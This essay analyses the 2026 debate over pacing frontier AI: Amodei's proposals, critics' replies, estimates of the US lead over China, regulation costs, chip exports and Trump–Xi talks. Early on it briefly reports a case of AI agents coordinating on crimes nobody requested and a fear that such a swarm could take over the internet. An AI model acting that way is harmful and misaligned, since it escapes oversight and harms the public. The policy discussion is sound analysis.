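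Dean Ball, a former adviser in Trump's White House who also signed, wanted something less drastic, a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". On this reading, the signatories want to prevent a sudden jump once AI systems can do AI research themselves. The United States would lose its lead under such a limit only if China were close to making the same jump. Samuel Hammond, another supporter, admitted that his plan for a pact among American companies "still leaves open the China question". He wanted to take up that question afterwards, though critics could fairly call it the hard part of the problem.

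In September, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow AI development. He said AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the Hugging Face attack had shown a swarm of AI agents working together on crimes nobody had asked for. He feared that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He argued that his plan, which starts with outside evaluators and ends with an attempt at global coordination, could allow time for safety work without giving up America's lead.

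He also wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. His company, Anthropic, had already argued in a paper imagining the year 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and shouldn't make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asked what a "lead" consists of, how long it lasts and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. He also saw a contradiction, because there is little reason to assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes strong enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances.

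The reaction in Chinese state media was hostile. *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relays criticism from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Beijing seems unlikely to let outside evaluators into DeepSeek on the recommendation of Anthropic's CEO, since he also wants to cut off its chips.

In the United States, the heads of rival companies quickly agreed with Amodei. Sam Altman promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that Jensen Huang had come out against slowing down two days before the essay. Sacks called the worry a panic. Trump rejected pacing as a gift to China, and two days after the essay he called its premise a "sick conspiracy". Grech (2026) recounts in *Dario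 Is Right* that Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

Trump's objection about China would be a good one if pacing delayed the United States by more months than it can spare, but his slogan is not evidence that it would. His administration was less dismissive than he was. By November it had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and a White House accord had called for the whole industry to take steps like Amodei's embedded evaluators.

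A better objection to Amodei's plan is Guillaume Verdon's older complaint that people who ask to slow a system down really want to control it. Amodei wants the leading companies to agree on limits with the government's help, partly because some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without it. That is close to the cartel Verdon warned about in 2023. Defenders of pacing can reply that outside evaluators and public rules would curb abuse, but a limit on progress tends to protect whoever is ahead when it starts.

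### How long a lead would have to last

On November 30, Amodei published a second essay, with principles for a federal law. The most novel principle was a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic would voluntarily try a 14-day version. He also rejected Verdon's position that liability alone can make AI safe, and opposed a broad override of state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarizes Amodei's brief answer on China: the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

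Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, replied the next day that this is not enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seems determined to race regardless, he thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it can without losing, while trying to slow China down.

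His group also estimated the effect of the waiting period. If the longer version took effect in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay these by about two and four weeks, respectively. These figures are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, but they show a problem with domestic pacing, since a rule that shortens the US lead by only two months also gives safety researchers only about two more months. Gaining years this way would require the US to be years ahead or China to slow down too.

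Lifland and the accelerationists agree that the US lead is short but draw opposite conclusions from it. Much of Lifland's disagreement with Amodei is about how hard the safety problem is. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland doubts that researchers are a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligence safe.

An American pause would be most useful if Chinese leaders also believed that AI could escape control. If they don't, they are still playing the original prisoner's dilemma, and the pause gives them the payoff of 4. Noah Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, therefore concludes that someone has to make China "properly scared" too. Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, adds that China will not sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten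 throttling to get a mutual one. Both points count against Amodei's combination of export controls and cooperation. They also raise a practical problem for Lifland, because Chinese negotiators could keep talking while their engineers caught up. His fallback limits the damage only if American officials can tell when China is stalling.

The online essay *Pause from behind* considers the race from China's side. In its simple model, the country in second place may do best by dropping out, because the leader can then go slowly and is less likely to build something that kills everyone. China is unlikely to volunteer, but the model suggests that slowing down could be in its own interest.

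### The race as a story

Some governance scholars think these replies concede too much to the accelerationists. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge calls the race "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a 2026 book chapter. He argues that there is little evidence that China is racing towards superintelligence, and that acting as if it were could start such a race. The AI Now Institute has long argued that the race narrative helps technology companies fend off regulation, as it did for Zuckerberg in 2018.

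Critics see self-interest both in those who want to race and in those who want to slow down. Transformer lists defence contracts worth up to $10 billion for the data company Palantir, which would benefit from a race, and a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022 for Scale, which prepares data for training AI. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning that competition, preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) also takes the warning seriously but argues that it shouldn't become a pretext for entrenching American labs or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

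Robert O'Callahan, who signed the July statement, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. He suspects that talk of ulterior motives is partly a way to avoid a frightening thought. He is probably right about his colleagues, but sincere people, including accelerationists, can still work for companies that would profit from what they propose. Nvidia makes money if China can buy its chips, and Anthropic gains if Chinese competitors can't. The two companies want opposite policies and each would profit from its own, so their financial interests don't establish which is right, but those interests are a reason to check both companies' claims about China against sources with less at stake.

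The charge that the race story is wrong does more damage than the charge that it is self-fulfilling, because a large part of the case for speed fails if China is not racing. The claim that the story can fulfil itself doesn't depend on evidence of what China is doing, and the trust dilemma explains how it could happen. In the middle row of the table above, each country holds back only if it is at least 38% confident that the other will too. American officials who hear every week that China is sprinting will fall below that level and race, whether or not the story is true. Chinese officials can then cite real American behaviour as their reason for racing, and Andreessen's hope that American AI will dominate even China gives them another.

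Accelerationists can reasonably reply that American alarm began as a response to China's own 2017 plan. Rhetoric also matters less than the 2022 chip restrictions, which would have given Beijing a motive to build its own industry however Washington had explained them. And if American officials wrongly assume that China is holding back, they may discover the mistake too late to recover. That last worry is a reason to watch China closely and keep the ability to speed up again, but it justifies racing now only for someone who also thinks the danger from the AI itself is small.

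## Evidence on the US lead, China's aims and the cost of regulation

In late 2026 the best American models are probably six to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and the United States has about seven times as much compute. The United States would easily keep a lead of that size under a law that requires safety testing, but would lose it during a one-year pause that China ignored. It is much harder to establish whether China would ignore a pause, because neither government appears to have proposed a slowdown to the other.

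### How large the lead is

The sevenfold figure comes from Dan Wang, who writes about China at Stanford's Hoover Institution, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. If he is right, China has at most an eighth of the world's compute.

The best-documented Chinese site is Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its computing capacity in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They identified the cooling units in satellite photographs, calculated how much heat those units could remove, and inferred how much power the computers inside could draw. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to infer which chips were probably installed. They estimated that Horinger's capacity equals that of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval from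 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much capacity.

Comparing the biggest sites would exaggerate the gap between the two countries if China spread its chips over more places, but Huawei's total sales also look small. By the end of March 2026, it had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips, the main type at Horinger. Each has about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100, so together they equalled roughly 690,000 H100s. Colossus 2 alone now has the equivalent of about 1.1 million. Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips that they bought before the controls, smuggled in or rent abroad, and those are harder to count.

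The gap between models is narrower. Wang puts it at six to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper limit. Epoch AI, using an index that combines many benchmarks, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. The gap between open and closed models is only roughly the same as the gap between Chinese and American ones.

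Public benchmarks tend to understate how far behind the trailing models are, because developers can train on the questions or on similar ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. The longer estimates are therefore probably more accurate, but even they leave out any models that American companies keep for their own use.

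Accelerationists are right that China is close behind. But the gaps in compute and spending make it less likely that a small delay would end the US lead. Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told a House committee that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

Some Chinese progress also depends on American progress. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation. Anthropic is an interested party because it wants a crackdown on distillation, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much they helped. If they helped a lot, an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have to wait longer for better models to distil.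 This effect would fade as they caught up and ran out of better models to copy. A successful crackdown would lengthen the American lead but make Chinese progress less dependent on American companies.

### What regulation costs in speed

The blogger Scott Alexander made an unusually explicit estimate of the cost of AI safety regulation in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025). For duties like those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, he looked at the cost of testing models for catastrophic abilities. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed a large company $25 million for testing and guessed that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most a thousandth of the training cost. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity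 and delay would bring the real cost to about 1%. He added another 1% for the outside audits and chip tracking that campaigners might ask for next.

Alexander assumed that America had ten times China's compute and that this was worth a lead of one to two years. If training costs 2% more, the advantage falls from 10 times to about 9.8. Converting that into time requires one more assumption, that every equal percentage increase in compute buys the same number of months. The lead then shrinks by

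$$\frac{\log 1.02}{\log 10} \times (12 \text{ to } 24 \text{ months}) \approx 0.1 \text{ to } 0.2 \text{ months},$$

or three to six days. Wang's newer figures, seven times the compute and six to nine months, give two or three days.

The 1% figure is the weakest part of the estimate because it comes from private conversations. A rule can also delay a company without costing it much money, and the effect depends on what is delayed. If a test holds up a release by a month, the developer loses a month of sales but can keep training the next model.

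A measure's effect on the US lead can be calculated in months, without estimating its cost in money. Suppose the measure slows American progress by a fraction $s$ over $T$ months, and a fraction $d$ of that slowdown passes to China because Chinese companies have less to copy. The lead then shrinks by $s(1-d)T$ months. The slowdowns below are illustrative and use $T = 24$.

| Measure | American slowdown | Lead lost if China keeps its pace | Lead lost if half the slowdown passes on |
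|---|---|---|---|
| Light testing rule | 1% | 0.24 months (a week) | 0.12 months (four days) |
| Ten such rules | 10% | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |
| One-year pause | 50% | 12 months | 6 months |

The testing rule would cause a delay far smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of the lead. The year-long pause would leave the United States three to six months behind if China kept its pace. If half of the American slowdown passed on to China, the United States would finish between level and three months ahead, but that assumption is generous for a whole year because there would be less and less to copy. The effect of Amodei's 60-to-90-day waiting period falls between those of the testing rule and the pause. The AI Futures Project estimated that it would cause a two-month delay, which would use up between a fifth and a third of the lead.

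Accelerationists can reply that the effects of rules add up. Ten testing rules would reduce the US lead by between a quarter and two-fifths. That is a real loss, but anyone making this argument should be able to name the ten rules. Alexander worries more about laws on how businesses use AI, such as Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination, because he expects China to compete mainly by applying AI.

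He also thinks some safety rules could lengthen the lead. SB 53 requires developers to disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle.

### Whether China is running the same race

Beijing's published plans are mostly about using AI. The State Council's AI+ Initiative of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, continues this programme and treats general AI cautiously, as something to explore. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes the direction of Chinese companies partly to government policy and partly to constraints on the industry.

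Alexander calls China's strategy "fast follow", meaning that China accepts its models will be a year or two behind American ones and tries to win by putting them into factories, drones and robots sooner. He infers that Chinese leaders mostly don't believe in superintelligence, because anyone who did would find such a gap alarming.

Some heads of Chinese companies believe in AGI. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has described it as the company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that the final aim was artificial superintelligence. Their companies are building China's frontier models, so the government's preference for applications doesn't determine what those models will be able to do.

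China regulates AI and is stricter than the United States about approval before release. Since August 2023, a company offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with regulators. Under the accompanying technical standard, developers prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and their models must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. SB 53 does not require approval before release, and Biden's executive order did not either. China's rules were already in force when Biden signed the order, which undercuts Sacks's complaint that it held back only American companies.

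The Chinese rules mainly protect the Communist Party from criticism, and they exempt models that a company uses only internally, where a loss of control might well begin. This makes them weak evidence that Beijing would stop a dangerous project. But Chinese companies have stayed within a year of the frontier under these rules, so publishing a safety plan seems unlikely to ruin an American company.

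Published plans can't rule out a secret programme. A programme on the scale of the largest American projects would need many chips, and the estimates for Horinger and for Huawei's sales are some evidence that China didn't have enough of its own in 2026. But Chinese claims are difficult to check. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, describes a 100,000-chip cluster in Zhengzhou made entirely with Chinese technology. If the chips were Huawei's 910Cs, the cluster would nearly equal Horinger, but 100,000 weaker chips might equal only a small part of it.

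### Whether China would slow down too

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. In May they agreed that their governments should hold talks on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At their September summit in Washington they agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They agreed to no binding limits. In *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, Mills (2026) reports that Trump intended to "leave it exactly where it is" on regulation, while Xi called for AI to remain "under human control".

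Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on November 19 to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also talked about superintelligence without discussing what it meant. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gives the most specific account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), saying the two leaders agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved. This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the new pledge will work.

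None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI, and Bessent insisted in the same interview that American labs must keep their lead. The talks show that China will discuss AI risks with its main rival, but they are weak evidence that it would give up months of progress. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

A joint slowdown would also need verification, and the Horinger estimate suggests that outsiders can measure compute only roughly from a distance. Cottier and Bye had high-resolution photographs and sales estimates, yet the top of their range is almost four times the bottom. A country could exceed a compute limit by a wide margin before satellite images revealed it. It could also rent chips abroad.

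On-site inspectors would do better, as would chips that report their location and activity. But Beijing would have to trust devices inside American chips, and in July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

### Chip exports as a test of consistency

Anyone who opposes a testing law because it might shorten the US lead by a week should be far more worried about selling China the chips the lead depends on. Yet Sacks has both fought AI safety rules and favoured selling it chips.

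Alexander compares the effects of chip exports, smuggling and safety rules on the US lead, using projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, the ratio would fall to 10. It would fall to about 2 if the US government also approved the Nvidia chip then under discussion for export to China. Alexander estimates that safety rules would reduce a tenfold advantage to 9.8.

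Trump refused to let Nvidia sell China that chip, the B30A, but in December 2025 he agreed to let it sell the older H200. Even the H200 exceeds the export controls' performance threshold almost tenfold, according to the Institute for Progress. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would supply China with more computing power for AI than its own factories could match before 2028 or 2029.

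Sacks and Nvidia argue that selling chips to China keeps its developers on American technology and deprives Huawei of customers. Jensen Huang says that China is "right behind us" in chips, so a ban would mostly hand it the market. Some evidence supports the point about dependence. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training while they can get them.

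Alexander replies that Beijing wants to be self-sufficient whatever Washington does, and would use American chips while it built its own. He also argues that if scarcity makes Chinese engineers more efficient, as some people say, then America should impose far stricter safety rules on its own companies to make their engineers more efficient too.

Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy, but that there had been "a paucity of orders" as China built up its own industry. If few Chinese companies buy it, the sales won't keep them dependent on Nvidia, as supporters of the sales hoped, or give China the three million chips that critics feared.

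The controls have clearly held Huawei back. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's total compute output at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to fall from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as Chinese factories produce more. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte to grow from nearly three times to nine over the same period, which would cancel much of Huawei's gain. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Horinger site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has today.

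Smuggling and renting have weakened the chip controls. A commentary reposted in ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) alleges that $10 billion of restricted Nvidia chips have reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. At $40,000 each, that would be 250,000 chips, more than twice the number Huawei has running at Horinger. Huang told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws.

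In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close some of these routes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence before using advanced chips to provide significant compute to Chinese-headquartered companies. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned customers.

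Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) considers a mixture of deal-making and enforcement more likely than a consistent policy of either. Both occurred in November 2026. The new rule took effect on the 19th. Within days, after receiving "input from senior levels of the United States government", Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, whom it had dismissed 11 days earlier.
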